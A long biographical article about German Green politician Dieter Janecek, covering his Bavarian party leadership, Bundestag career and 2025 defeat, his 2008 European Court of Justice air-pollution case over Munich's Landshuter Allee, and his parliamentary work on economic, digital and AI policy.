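# Dieter Janecek: German Green politician and former federal maritime coordinator

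## Career in the Greens and the Bundestag

Dieter Janecek (born 25 May 1976 in Pirmasens) is a German politician of Alliance 90/The Greens. He co-chaired the party in Bavaria from 2008 to 2014 and sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from 2013 to 2025. From 2023 to 2025 he was also Federal Government Coordinator for the Maritime Economy and Tourism at the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs. In 2008, as a private plaintiff, he won a European Court of Justice ruling that lets residents demand action plans against air pollution.

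He no longer holds any of these offices. He lost his Bundestag seat in the election of 23 February 2025, and many online profiles, including his own English website, are out of date on this.

### The Bavarian party

German parties have a powerful branch in each federal state. In the Greens, local associations send delegates to a state conference, where they elect a state board with two chairs of equal rank, at least one of them a woman. A paid office under a managing director handles the daily business. The branch also chooses and ranks the party's Bundestag candidates in its state, which later mattered a great deal to Janecek.

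He studied political science at the Bavarian School of Public Policy in Munich. He first belonged to the Green association in Rottal-Inn, a rural district in Lower Bavaria, and moved to Munich around 2000. Janecek writes in *About me* that he became treasurer of the Green Youth, the party's youth wing, on a state board that also included Ludwig Hartmann, who later led the Greens in the Bavarian state parliament. He then chaired the youth wing from 2001 to 2003.

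Janecek moved into paid party work through Sepp Daxenberger, a farmer and mayor of Waging am See who became state chairman of the Greens. He followed Daxenberger into the state office in 2003 to run internal communications, and he credits Daxenberger's personality with shaping him over the years. Janecek became managing director in 2006, so he was running the party's organisation in Bavaria when the air pollution ruling came in July 2008.

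Three months later, in October 2008, the delegates elected him co-chair. At 32 he was the youngest person to have held the post. He shared it with Theresa Schopper until 2013 and then with Sigi Hagl. The delegates re-elected him in 2010 and 2012. Janecek gives the dates of these votes but not the vote shares or his positions in the party's disputes of the period, so it is unclear how much support he had among the delegates and what programme he stood on.

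The election results of those years are also weak evidence about his leadership. At the state election of 28 September 2008, a few weeks before Janecek took over, the Greens won 9.4%, and the Christian Social Union (CSU), the conservative party that has long dominated Bavaria, lost its absolute majority. At the only state election during his time as co-chair, on 15 September 2013, the Greens slipped to 8.6% and the CSU regained its majority. But the Greens were losing support all over Germany that autumn. A week later they won 8.4% at the federal election, down from 10.7% four years earlier, which was a larger drop than in Bavaria.

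During these years he also sat on the district committee of Neuhausen-Nymphenburg, a neighbourhood council in the west of Munich, and in the district parliament of Upper Bavaria, an elected body that mainly handles social and psychiatric care. He held both seats until he entered the Bundestag. He and Katharina Schulze, another Munich Green who later led the party's members in the state parliament, started a cycling campaign called the Munich Bike Initiative.

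He held both the state chairmanship and his new Bundestag seat for a year. In October 2014 he did not run for chairman again because, he writes, he wanted to concentrate on his parliamentary work.

### Entering the Bundestag through the list

Voters in a Bundestag election have two votes. The first is for a candidate in the local constituency, where the candidate with the most votes wins. The second is for a party's state list, its ranked list of candidates in one German state. The second votes decide how many seats each party gets. Up to 2021, constituency winners always took their seats, and a party then filled the rest of its share by going down the list. A politician could lose his constituency at every election and still spend many years in parliament if his party kept placing him high on its list.

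From 2013 on, Janecek stood for the Bundestag in München-West/Mitte, which covers western and central Munich. The CSU won the constituency every time, with Hans-Peter Uhl in 2013 and Stephan Pilsinger from 2017. Janecek entered the Bundestag through the Green state list in 2013, 2017 and 2021.

This is not unusual. The official notice of candidates for 2021 listed three of Pilsinger's opponents as sitting members of the Bundestag: Janecek, Lukas Köhler of the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) and Paul Podolay of the far-right AfD (Stadt München, 2021). None of them could have won his seat in this constituency, because Pilsinger held it.

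In the 2021 contest, the CSU won 27.0% of first votes and the Greens 26.9%, according to the final results from Statistisches Amt München, the city's statistical office. Wikipedia's *Munich West/Centre (electoral district)* gives the count as 53,311 to 53,174, a gap of 137 votes. The Greens led on second votes, 27.5% to 23.0%.

Janecek polled slightly below his party, while Pilsinger polled four points above his. The most likely explanation is vote-splitting on the centre-right. The FDP got 13.4% of second votes but its candidate only 9.7% of first votes, and FDP voters who split their ballots had an obvious reason to prefer the CSU candidate to a Green. District totals cannot prove who switched. The defeat did not keep Janecek out of the Bundestag at the time, because he was again elected through the party list.

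### Posts in parliament

A party's members in the Bundestag form a parliamentary group, which assigns committee seats and spokesperson posts. A spokesperson presents the group's position on a subject and usually drafts much of it, but has no executive power. Janecek worked on economic and digital subjects throughout.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Member, economic affairs committee | 2013–2025 |
| Member, Digital Agenda committee | 2013–2021 |
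| Spokesperson for economic policy | 2013–2017 and 2021–January 2023 |
| Spokesperson for the digital economy | from April 2018 |
| Spokesperson for industrial policy | October 2019–2025 |
| Member, AI study commission | 2018–2020 |

The AI study commission was the Bundestag's Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence, made up of members of parliament and outside experts. The start dates for the digital and industrial posts come from the parliamentary group's announcements of 17 April 2018 and 15 October 2019. The end date of the digital post is less certain, but he cannot have held it after his time in the Bundestag. He gave up the economic policy brief in January 2023, when he became Federal Coordinator, and Sandra Detzer took it over.

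Janecek did not chair the Bundestag's economic affairs committee or its Digital Agenda committee, although he is listed as "Chairman" of both on his English website, and his author profile at the Green European Journal repeats the second title. In the 2017 to 2021 parliamentary term, the period the website describes, Klaus Ernst of the Left Party chaired the economic affairs committee, and two Free Democrats, first Jimmy Schulz and then Manuel Höferlin, chaired the Digital Agenda committee.

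The mistake almost certainly comes from translating the German word *Obmann*. An Obmann, or group coordinator, leads one parliamentary group's work in a committee. He agrees the agenda with his counterparts from the other groups and keeps his own colleagues in line. The committee's chair is a different person, who runs the meetings. An older platform.coop profile, *Dieter Janecek*, is much closer to the German meaning, calling him "Chairman of the Green parliamentary group" for the Digital Agenda committee. It lists him as an ordinary member for economic affairs, so he may have become group coordinator there only later. The English text on his own site is an unfinished translation, in which one sentence starts in German and then starts again in English.

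After the 2021 election, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Free Democrats negotiated a federal government known as the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. Janecek belonged to the Green delegation in the working group on innovation and research, as Progressive Governance's profile *Dieter Janecek* (2022) also records. Thomas Losse-Müller led the group for the Social Democrats, Katharina Fegebank for the Greens and Lydia Hüskens for the Free Democrats. It was one of 22 groups, each of which sent a draft to the parties' chief negotiators. Janecek had a say in the research draft but was not among those who settled the coalition agreement, so no particular passage in it can readily be credited to him.

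In January 2022, Janecek took the initiative on a question well outside his usual subjects, compulsory vaccination against COVID-19. The parliamentary groups had left their members free to vote as they wished, and he and five other members from the Greens and the FDP proposed a middle course. Every unvaccinated adult would first have to attend a counselling session, and if too few people then got vaccinated, vaccination would become compulsory from the age of 50. The six later merged their plan with a stricter one and raised the age to 60. The Bundestag rejected the compromise that April.

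### The 2025 election and after

The traffic-light coalition collapsed in November 2024, and Germany held an early election on 23 February 2025. Janecek ran again in München-West/Mitte, this time without a place on the state list.

Janecek is the only Green constituency candidate in Bavaria who is not on the party's state list. The list, published in *Lists for individual Länder of parties* by the Bundeswahlleiterin (federal returning officer), has 62 names. It includes the Green candidates in the other 46 of Bavaria's 47 constituencies, with the candidate for München-Nord in last place.

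It is not clear why he was missing from the list. A candidate who had merely fallen out of favour could still have had a hopeless place near the bottom, as dozens of others did, so he probably chose at some point not to take one. He may never have sought a place, or he may have sought a good one and failed. Competition for the good places was stiff, particularly for men. Women hold every odd-numbered place, which left seven of the first fourteen open to men, and men filled all seven, from the former group leader Anton Hofreiter in second place to Stefan Schmidt in fourteenth.

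Without the list, he could return to the Bundestag only by winning his constituency, and he lost by a wide margin. The 2025 figures come from the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Elected in constituency*.

| München-West/Mitte | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilsinger (CSU), first votes | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| Janecek (Greens), first votes | 26.9% | 28.9% |
| CSU, second votes | 23.0% | 28.7% |
| Greens, second votes | 27.5% | 25.0% |

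Janecek gained two percentage points while his party lost ground, and his 60,243 votes were about 7,500 more than the Greens' party-list votes. Many people who preferred another party must have voted for him, perhaps because they knew he could not keep his seat through the party list. But Pilsinger gained almost eight points and finished 11,957 votes ahead.

Part of that gain may have come from the absence of an AfD candidate in the constituency in 2025, when 18,822 people there voted for the party's list. Some of them evidently left the first vote blank or spoiled it, since there were 2,726 invalid first votes and only 395 invalid second votes. Others probably chose Pilsinger. For Janecek to have won the seat, an AfD candidate would have had to take nearly 12,000 votes from Pilsinger alone, close to two thirds of the AfD's list vote. That is conceivable, but it can't be determined from the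 results.

A new electoral law also applied for the first time in 2025. It fixes the Bundestag at 630 members and gives constituency winners seats only if their party's second votes in the state entitle it to enough of them. This did not hurt Janecek, because the Greens in Bavaria had earned far more seats than they had constituency winners, so a victory in Munich would have given him a seat.

Janecek lost his Bundestag seat in 2025 despite winning 28.9% of first votes in München-West/Mitte, the Greens' best constituency in Bavaria. The party won 25.0% of second votes there, against 12.0% in the state as a whole, according to Bayern's *GRÜNE*, the state's results page. Its worst result was 5.0% in Schwandorf, in the east of the state, but the Green candidate there, Tina Winklmann, was seventh on the party list and kept her seat.

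His government post went soon afterwards. In May 2025 the new federal government made Christoph Ploß, a Christian Democrat from Hamburg, Federal Coordinator.

It is unclear what public work Janecek has done since. The City of Munich's official notice of candidates for the 2025 election listed him as a communications consultant and member of parliament, but it is not known whether he has returned to consulting. His website does not clarify this. In May 2026, its English home page still announced his candidacy for the election of 26 September 2021 and the prospect of a Green chancellor.

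## The court case on air pollution in Munich

Environmental lawyers know Janecek for a lawsuit he brought in 2005 as a resident of a busy street in Munich. The European ruling came on 25 July 2008, shortly before he became co-chair of the Bavarian Greens. He had outside help. Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH), an environmental association that often goes to court, writes in Right to Clean Air's *Lawsuits and decisions* that it supported a Munich resident's suit between 2005 and 2007. Janecek's lawyer, Remo Klinger, later represented DUH in its lawsuits over diesel bans.

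### Fine dust on the Landshuter Allee

The Landshuter Allee is part of the Mittlerer Ring, Munich's inner ring road. About 131,000 vehicles a day used it in 2005, and the rows of buildings on either side trap the exhaust. A state measuring station opened there in July 2004, three metres from the road. Janecek's home was about 900 metres north of the station, according to the European Court of Justice's judgment in his case, *Dieter Janecek v Freistaat Bayern* (2008).

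The station measures PM10, airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across. On a street like this, they come from exhaust, tyre and brake wear, and dust that traffic stirs up. Two EU limits for PM10 became binding on 1 January 2005. The yearly average could not exceed 40 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), and the daily average could exceed 50 µg/m³ on no more than 35 days a year.

The Landshuter Allee had 107 such days in 2005 and 92 in 2006, according to the *Luftreinhalte-/Aktionsplan für die Stadt München, 1. Fortschreibung* (2007), an update of Munich's air quality plan by the Regierung von Oberbayern, the state authority for Upper Bavaria. The annual average was also too high in both years. In 2007 the count fell to 53, mainly because of a mild winter, but this was still about 50% more than the law allowed.

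The EU's framework law on air quality at the time was Directive 96/62/EC. Article 8(3) required governments to prepare a plan for reaching the limit wherever pollution was already above it. Article 7(3) required them to draw up an action plan earlier, as soon as there was a risk of exceeding a limit. This plan had to include short-term measures to reduce that risk and to shorten any period above the limit. Article 7(3) did not specify what a resident could do if the government failed to act, which was the issue in Janecek's case.

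### The claim in the German courts

Munich already had an air quality action plan, which Bavaria had put into force on 28 December 2004. Janecek asked the Munich Administrative Court to order the state to draw up another for the area around the Landshuter Allee, with short-term measures to keep particulate pollution there from exceeding the daily limit on more than the permitted 35 days a year. The court dismissed the suit.

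On 18 May 2006 the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court ruled partly in Janecek's favour. It held that residents could demand an action plan and ordered Bavaria to draw one up. But residents could not insist on measures that would guarantee compliance in the short term. The plan had to pursue that goal only as far as was possible and proportionate. Both sides appealed to the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig.

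The federal judges were more sceptical than the Bavarian ones. They thought neither German law nor Article 7(3) gave an individual a right to an action plan. In their view, failing to adopt a plan was unlawful but did not infringe Janecek's own rights, because he could protect his health by demanding particular measures from the authorities instead. They acknowledged that some lawyers read EU law differently, and that a 1991 European judgment against Germany seemed to support that reading. On 29 March 2007 they suspended the case and asked the European Court of Justice how to interpret the article. In this procedure the European judges only answer questions about EU law, and the national court then decides the case.

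Janecek's second case concerned measures outside any action plan. The Federal Administrative Court decided it on 27 September 2007, ten months before the European ruling. According to the German federal environment agency's *Aktionspläne, Überschreitungen und aktuelle Messwerte*, citizens affected by PM10 levels above the limits can demand proportionate measures from the authorities, even if there is no action plan.

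Residents of polluted German streets already had a legal remedy before the European judges ruled. Accounts that begin in July 2008 omit this and overstate how much the ruling changed in Germany. However, a right to individual measures is weaker than a right to a plan, because PM10 comes from many sources. Someone who sues over one measure has to show why the authorities should choose it. Authorities drawing up a plan have to consider traffic, industry and heating together.

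### The European ruling

The European Court of Justice heard the case on 5 June 2008 and decided it without an opinion from its advocate general, an independent legal adviser. The court's rules allow this when a case raises no new point of law, so the judges seem to have regarded Janecek's claim as an application of the court's 1991 rulings against Germany in a series of cases about air and drinking water.

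The Netherlands argued that people had no right to an action plan because member states had wide discretion over whether to adopt one and what to put in it. Austria accepted that people could enforce the limit values but denied that they could demand a plan. The European Commission sided with Janecek on this point.

The CJEU agreed with Janecek and the Commission. Article 7(3) placed a clear obligation on governments, and individuals can rely on a directive against public bodies where its terms are unconditional and precise enough. Ruling this out in principle would undermine the directive's binding force, especially when it aims to protect public health. Anyone "directly concerned" by a risk of exceeding the limits must therefore be able to require an action plan, in court if necessary, even though German law offered other remedies.

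Janecek did less well on the content of the plan. The judges held that governments only have to take short-term measures that can minimize the risk of exceeding the limits and gradually bring pollution back below them, taking into account the circumstances and "all opposing interests". Governments do not have to ensure that pollution never exceeds the limits. National courts can check whether the measures are adequate.

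This is close to what the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court had decided two years earlier. Janecek had won the right to a plan, but not the guarantee of 35 days that he had originally sued for. The Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Pressemitteilung Nr. 58/08* (2008) puts the right to a plan in its headline and the restriction on the plan's content directly underneath.

### Did the ruling create Munich's low-emission zone?

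The dates do not support the common claim that the ruling forced Munich to introduce its low-emission zone, an area that vehicles may enter only with a sticker showing that they meet an emission standard. The dates for the zone up to 2007 come from an official timeline by the Regierung von Oberbayern.

| Date | Janecek's cases | Low-emission zone |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2006 | Bavarian court orders an action plan | |
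| 26 July 2006 | | City council votes for a zone from October 2007 |
| 29 March 2007 | Federal court refers the first case | |
| 18 September 2007 | | City committee postpones the start to 1 October 2008 at the latest |
| 27 September 2007 | Federal court decides the second case | |
| 5 May to 20 June 2008 | | Public consultation |
| 25 July 2008 | European ruling | |
| 1 October 2008 | | Zone opens |

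The council had voted for the zone two years before the European ruling, and the city began its publicity campaign two weeks before the ruling. The Bavarian environment ministry announced the zone in its *Zweite Fortschreibung des Luftreinhalte-/Aktionsplans für die Landeshauptstadt München* (2008), giving as its reason that PM10 and nitrogen dioxide had again exceeded their limits.

The judgment does not mention low-emission zones either, and it does not order anyone to adopt a plan. Right to Clean Air wrongly claims that the city "had to develop an air quality plan" as a result. The defendant was the state of Bavaria, a plan had existed since 2004, and the case still had to go back to Leipzig for a decision.

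It is more plausible that Janecek's lawsuits as a whole had some influence. The council voted for the zone ten weeks after the Bavarian court's order, although the order was not yet final because of the appeals. The state authority, the Regierung von Oberbayern, also relied on both of his German cases when it justified the zone in its *Luftreinhalte-/Aktionsplan für die Stadt München, 2. Fortschreibung* (2008). The September 2007 decision provided a test for when there is a risk of exceeding a limit. The March 2007 decision provided the principle that the limits protect people against actual danger, which gave residents' health more weight against drivers' interests. The plan's main text does not refer to the European ruling.

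But given the readings, German law required Bavaria to update its plan anyway. The zone also could not start until the federal government introduced the stickers in March 2007. There is no direct evidence that the council acted because of Janecek.

The zone also left out his street. It covered 44 square kilometres inside the Mittlerer Ring, where about 420,000 people lived, but excluded the ring road because the planners expected a ban there to push traffic into less suitable streets. For roads inside the ring, they calculated 17% less particle exhaust and up to five fewer days above the limit, which they considered a minimum. On the Landshuter Allee, heavy traffic had already fallen by 29% between July 2005 and early 2007, probably because of a new motorway link. Using a model, the state environment agency estimated that the lighter traffic there led to about 20 fewer days above the limit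 a year.

Munich planned to ban vehicles with red stickers from the zone starting in October 2010 and those with yellow stickers starting in October 2012, according to a study by the Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt (2010). The city has met both PM10 limits since 2012, according to a council paper by the city administration (Landeshauptstadt München). It is hard to tell how much the zone contributed, since the weather strongly affects PM10 from year to year and older vehicles were disappearing from the roads anyway.

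### Later law on the right to clean air

Two months before the ruling, the EU had adopted a new air quality directive, 2008/50/EC, which in 2010 replaced the one Janecek had relied on. The new directive no longer required governments to draw up a short-term action plan when there was a risk of exceeding a limit value, but allowed them to do so if they thought it appropriate. If the courts had read the Janecek ruling narrowly, it would have lost most of its use.

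Later rulings applied the reasoning of the 2008 *Janecek* ruling, which concerned short-term action plans, to long-term air quality plans. In *ClientEarth* (C-404/13), a British case about nitrogen dioxide, the European Court of Justice held in November 2014 that people directly concerned can demand such a plan once pollution exceeds a limit. The national court must then take any necessary measure, such as an order to the government, to get a plan that complies with the directive. The requirements for the plan's content were also stricter, because the 2008 directive required governments to keep the period above the limit "as short as possible", while *Janecek* had required only a gradual return to levels below the limit.

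Germany's Federal Administrative Court drew on the Janecek ruling in September 2013 to extend the right to a plan to environmental associations. DUH had already sued Bavaria over Munich's air in 2012 and won. Right to Clean Air gives DUH's account of what followed. Bavaria did not produce an adequate plan, and the courts threatened and then imposed penalty payments. The right to a plan was evidently of limited use because Bavaria was willing to pay them. In November 2017 DUH asked for the detention of those responsible. That request reached the European Court of Justice, which held in December 2019 that national courts are required to order detention in such a case only if national law provides a clear basis for it and the measure is proportionate.

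In December 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a resident of the Paris region who wanted €21 million from the French state for damage to his health (C-61/21). The court confirmed that individuals can demand an air quality plan, but held that breaches of the EU's air quality directives did not entitle them to compensation under EU law. National law could still provide for it.

Article 27 of Directive (EU) 2024/2881 now gives environmental associations and people with a sufficient interest the right to challenge air quality plans and short-term action plans in court, including a failure to adopt one. Janecek had to derive this right from general principles. Article 28 goes further than any of the rulings by allowing people whose health has suffered to claim compensation if the authorities intentionally or negligently broke the rules on plans. They will still have to prove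 that the breach caused their illness, which is likely to be hard with a pollutant that affects a whole city.

Member states have until 11 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. In Germany this involves the Federal Immission Control Act, under which Janecek sued, and the ordinance that contains the limit values.

### The Landshuter Allee today

The new directive also tightens the limits from 2030. The street would only just meet the new annual limits for particles, judging by provisional 2024 readings in the Landeshauptstadt München's *9. Fortschreibung Luftreinhaltplan* (2025). PM2.5 refers to dust particles less than 2.5 micrometres across.

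| Annual average, µg/m³ | Current limit | Limit from 2030 | Landshuter Allee, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM10 | 40 | 20 | 19 |
| PM2.5 | 25 | 10 | 10 |

The annual average for PM10 has fallen by more than half, from 45 µg/m³ in 2005 to 19 µg/m³. At that level, PM10 is very unlikely to exceed the old daily limit on more than 35 days a year. The new daily limit will be stricter, allowing no more than 18 days a year above 45 µg/m³.

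The dispute has since shifted to nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from diesel engines. Its annual average on the Landshuter Allee was still 66 µg/m³ in 2018, against a limit of 40. In October 2022 the city council approved a diesel ban in stages from 1 February 2023 and extended the low-emission zone to include the ring road, according to the Landeshauptstadt München's *Inkraftsetzung der 8. Fortschreibung des Luftreinhalteplans München* (2022). Janecek's old street thus became part of the zone more than 14 years after the zone opened.

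In March 2024 the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court required the city to ensure compliance with the pollution limit as soon as possible. The city took this to mean an average of no more than 40 µg/m³ in 2024 and a forecast of 38 or less for each of the next two years. Its consultants did not expect the street to meet the pollution limit reliably in 2025 if the speed limit stayed at 50 km/h, so the city planned to lower it to 30 km/h on part of the street.

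In January 2026 the city ordered an end to the 30 km/h limit, and residents of the Landshuter Allee sued. On 13 February the Munich Administrative Court, which had dismissed Janecek's claim two decades earlier, ordered the city to put the signs back up while the case continued.

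## Economic, digital and artificial intelligence policy in the Bundestag

Janecek's party was in opposition for his first eight years in the Bundestag, including all his time on the Digital Agenda committee. Opposition groups rarely get laws passed. They can propose motions asking parliament to call on the government to act, but the governing parties normally vote these down. They can also, without a majority, submit a minor interpellation (*Kleine Anfrage*), a list of questions that the federal government must answer in writing.

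The coalition government of the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) presented its artificial intelligence strategy on 15 November 2018. Six days earlier, in the Green motion *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Christmann, Janecek and colleagues (2018) had set out what they thought the strategy should contain. Anna Christmann was the motion's first signatory and handled it for the Greens in the research committee. Janecek was the second of 23 named signatories, and the text does not show which parts he wrote.

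He was the lead signatory of the interpellation that followed, which contained 72 questions for the government about its strategy. Colleagues and staff usually help with such lists, but the interpellation is better evidence of his personal interests.

### Industrial and digital policy

Several of the questions concern what Janecek's paper calls decentralised AI. Much AI software runs in large data centres, so a device has to send its data there and wait for the result. In a decentralised system, a chip in the car, robot or machine processes the data itself, so the device still works without an internet connection. Janecek wanted the government to make this a research priority. He thought the market would suit Germany's many small and medium-sized electronics companies.

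The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2019) replied that AI development did not follow a division between central and decentralised systems. It argued that autonomous machines already carried enough computing power and that many AI methods ran reliably on conventional computers. It promised to fund AI in autonomous systems generally. The reply answered the technical part of the question but did not address whether German companies would make the chips.

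In the motion, the Greens also called for the government to introduce its announced tax subsidy for research quickly, with a clear focus on innovative small and medium-sized firms. They probably reasoned that a large carmaker would do most of its research anyway, so subsidizing it would change little. The subsidy came into force in January 2020, but companies of every size could claim it. Smaller firms have been able to claim a higher rate only since 2024.

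A third proposal was a non-profit federal foundation for sustainability and social uses of digital technology, with a focus on AI. It would have funded projects that benefit society or the environment but promise too little profit for ordinary investors. The Greens pointed to similar foundations in Britain and Sweden, and an advisory board of young digital entrepreneurs had also put forward some form of the idea. When Janecek asked why the government had not taken it up, the government replied that the field was too varied for one central foundation. This objection was weak, because the foundation was meant to fund many different projects. A stronger objection would have been that the foundation might duplicate existing funding programmes.

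The Greens made more headway on public data. They wanted authorities to publish traffic, weather and environmental data, court judgments and land register entries, for example, without being asked, free of charge and in machine-readable form. Companies and researchers could then use the data to build services or train AI systems. Publishing land register entries is difficult because they show who owns what, and the Greens accepted in the motion that publication had to be weighed against the rights of the people concerned.

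The FDP welcomed this part of the motion. The government pointed out that federal authorities already had to publish data, with exceptions for personal data and public security. In 2021 parliament extended this duty to more federal bodies but still gave citizens no right to demand the data. The traffic-light coalition promised such a right later that year but did not introduce it.

### The 2018 motion on artificial intelligence

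The Greens justified their AI motion by arguing that Germany and Europe could only apply their own rules to AI if they could develop it themselves and did not depend on American or Chinese suppliers. They associated China with surveillance and the United States with the growing power of a few large companies, and wanted a European alternative to both.

They asked for €100 million in 2019 for independent AI institutes linked across Europe. The institutes would be non-profit organisations with more freedom over salaries than German universities have, and a scientific competition would decide their locations. Two groups of European researchers, ELLIS and CLAIRE, were campaigning for something similar. The government had set aside €500,000 for a Franco-German research network.

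Janecek later asked why the government had not taken up the ELLIS plan. The government replied that the researchers had addressed their proposals to Europe as a whole and that the member states had not yet discussed them. An ELLIS institute opened in Tübingen in 2023, with much of its money from a private foundation.

In the motion, the Greens also called for a dialogue on AI under the United Nations and a summit modelled on the climate conferences, where governments, researchers, companies and civil society would discuss AI's uses against climate change and its dangers in war. They wanted Germany to seek a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control, through negotiations under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

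Both UN demands have since moved forward, though there is no sign that the motion contributed. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Britain held the first of the summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and other governments have continued the series outside the UN.

Talks on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly. Governments have held them under the convention since 2014, but the ban that the Greens wanted is still a long way off. In late 2023, governments asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an international instrument, but left open whether it would be binding.

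### How parliament voted

The research committee recommended rejecting the motion on 12 December 2018. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against the motion, the Greens and the Left Party voted for it, and the FDP abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019).

The CDU/CSU wanted to connect research centres within Germany before seeking global agreements. It also warned that regulating too early would restrict scientific freedom, and preferred to wait for the Bundestag's new AI study commission. The Greens replied that parliament could do both. Their argument about timing was reasonable, since the commission did not report until October 2020, eleven months before the next election.

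The SPD thought the government's newer, broader strategy had superseded the motion. The FDP agreed with much of the text but thought it gave the state too large a role. The AfD called parts of it ideological and feared that Germany would lose know-how through European research partnerships. The Left Party supported the motion's focus on sustainability and the common good but was wary of a race in which every country wanted to lead.

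Other committees voted slightly differently. In the defence committee, the Left Party abstained, so only the Greens supported the motion. In the environment committee, the FDP voted against it. The Greens had asked there for early action to stop AI's electricity use from harming climate targets, while the FDP took the general view that AI and climate protection did not conflict.

Janecek and Christmann both spoke for the Greens when the motion returned to the full Bundestag on 15 February 2019 (Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 19/81*, 2019). The governing parties held more than half the seats, so the motion had no chance of passing.

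### The questions about the government's strategy

The government answered Janecek's interpellation two weeks before that debate. He mainly criticised the strategy for listing many sensible fields of action without setting priorities, deadlines or measures of success. The government rejected this criticism, saying that AI was developing so quickly that choosing priority applications would close off options.

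That is a reasonable argument against betting on one industry, but it does not explain why the government could not set a date for filling 100 new AI professorships, one of its few numerical targets. When asked how long this would take, the government said only that talks with the German states would begin soon. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, shared the opposition's impatience. On the day of the February debate, it urged the government to fill at least 20 of the professorships that year and to move from strategy to practice.

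Janecek also asked how the government would divide the €3 billion it had promised for AI up to 2025. The government could not yet break the sum down by year or between new and existing programmes, but would start to do so with the budget plans for 2020 to 2023. Its answer gives figures for 2019, which help to settle a dispute in the research committee. The Greens had complained that only €50 million was available that year, and the SPD had countered with €142.2 million.

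| Federal AI funding in the 2019 budget | € million |
|---|---|
| Research ministry | 61.5 |
| Economics ministry | 29.9 |
| Labour ministry | 0.84 |
| Additional AI fund | 50 |
| Total | 142.24 |

The Greens were counting only the additional fund, while the SPD was counting all AI funding. Parliament had blocked even the €50 million until the ministries agreed on a joint plan. The fund also allowed the ministries to commit a further €450 million for later years. In 2020 the government raised total AI funding from €3 billion to €5 billion as part of its pandemic stimulus package.

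Janecek asked whether the government had any estimates of how AI would affect the power consumption of computing. The government cited the assumption in a study for the economics ministry that German data centres' annual consumption would rise from 14 to 17 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) by 2030. It did not know how much of this was due to AI and was not planning specific measures to reduce AI's energy use.

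German data centres used about 20 TWh in 2024, according to estimates by the Berlin research institute Borderstep. Consumption therefore passed the level assumed for 2030 at least six years early. AI was not necessarily the cause, since ordinary cloud services also grew. But the assumed increase of only about a fifth in more than a decade was a poor basis for doing nothing.

In their motion, the Greens had proposed more research into energy-saving computing and a national strategy for it, but no cap on consumption. The traffic-light coalition later passed an Energy Efficiency Act, which has been in force since November 2023. It sets efficiency standards for data centres and requires new ones to reuse some of their waste heat, but does not limit their total electricity use either.

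### The AI study commission

The AI study commission began its work while the motion was going through parliament. The Bundestag sets up such commissions to prepare decisions on large and complicated subjects, and their recommendations are non-binding. This one was to examine the opportunities and risks of AI for the economy, society and the environment and recommend what the state should do.

The commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. They worked for two years and presented a report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020). The report appeared as Bundestag paper 19/23700.

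Six project groups did much of the detailed work, covering the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. The Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz (2020) lists Janecek as a full member of the mobility group, which also dealt with energy, logistics and the environment, and as a deputy in the economy group, where Danyal Bayaz held the Greens' full seat.

Janecek was probably also a deputy in the full commission. The Greens had two full seats for members of parliament, and four of their members sat in the project groups. Christmann and Tabea Rößner each had two full places in these groups, while Janecek and Bayaz each had one full place and one as a deputy.

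The mobility group met from October 2019 to July 2020 under Daniela Kluckert of the FDP. Janecek was its only Green member of parliament. Hannah Bast, an expert nominated by the Greens, was a deputy. The group's main recommendations are in the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020):

- Planners should treat roads, railways, aviation and shipping as one system, and public and private transport companies should exchange data in standard formats.
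- The state should encourage car-sharing and shared rides in the countryside, and turn trials of self-driving public transport into regular services.
- As the main owner of Deutsche Bahn, the national railway company, the federal government should oblige it to use existing AI technology as soon as possible and to set milestones for more.
- Europe should have rules of conduct for mobility platforms, to stop a few companies from dominating the market.
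- Lawmakers should clarify liability for self-driving vehicles, so that courts do not have to settle it case by case.

The group also warned that AI could increase energy use, both through computing and because people travel more when travel becomes easier. This matches the concern in Janecek's earlier questions, but the summary gives only the majority's position, so he may not have agreed with all of it. Members could add their dissents in the final report.

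To avoid slowing development, the group wanted to begin certifying AI systems under existing standards for other technology, and add new standards if necessary. That is hard to reconcile with its call for a research programme on how to verify AI systems, a field it considered almost unexplored. If nobody yet knows how to verify a system that learns from data, standards written for conventional machines may miss the ways it fails, though the group left room for stricter rules later.

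Bitkom (2020) praised the commission's final report as a reference work. The report's political effect is less clear. Earlier that year, the Greens had asked the government what it was doing about the commission's first recommendations. In the preface to their questions, they argued that such a commission only has an effect if the government takes up its proposals promptly (reproduced in the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*).

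### AI risk and regulation

In 2018, Janecek and his colleagues wrote mostly about risks that people could already observe, including discrimination, surveillance, the market power of large platforms and errors in automated decisions. The Greens thought automated decisions could be less discriminatory than human ones, but that a system trained on biased data would repeat the bias, for instance against job applicants who are women or from immigrant families.

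A draft by Christmann and colleagues on Janecek's website proposed stricter rules for systems used in more sensitive decisions. Where a system helped to decide about public benefits, education, health care or credit, the law would require the decision to be traceable and the data used to be disclosed. For less sensitive uses, a check when someone suspected a problem could be enough. People with reasonable grounds for suspecting discrimination could challenge a decision in court or before an arbitration body, and consumer associations could also sue.

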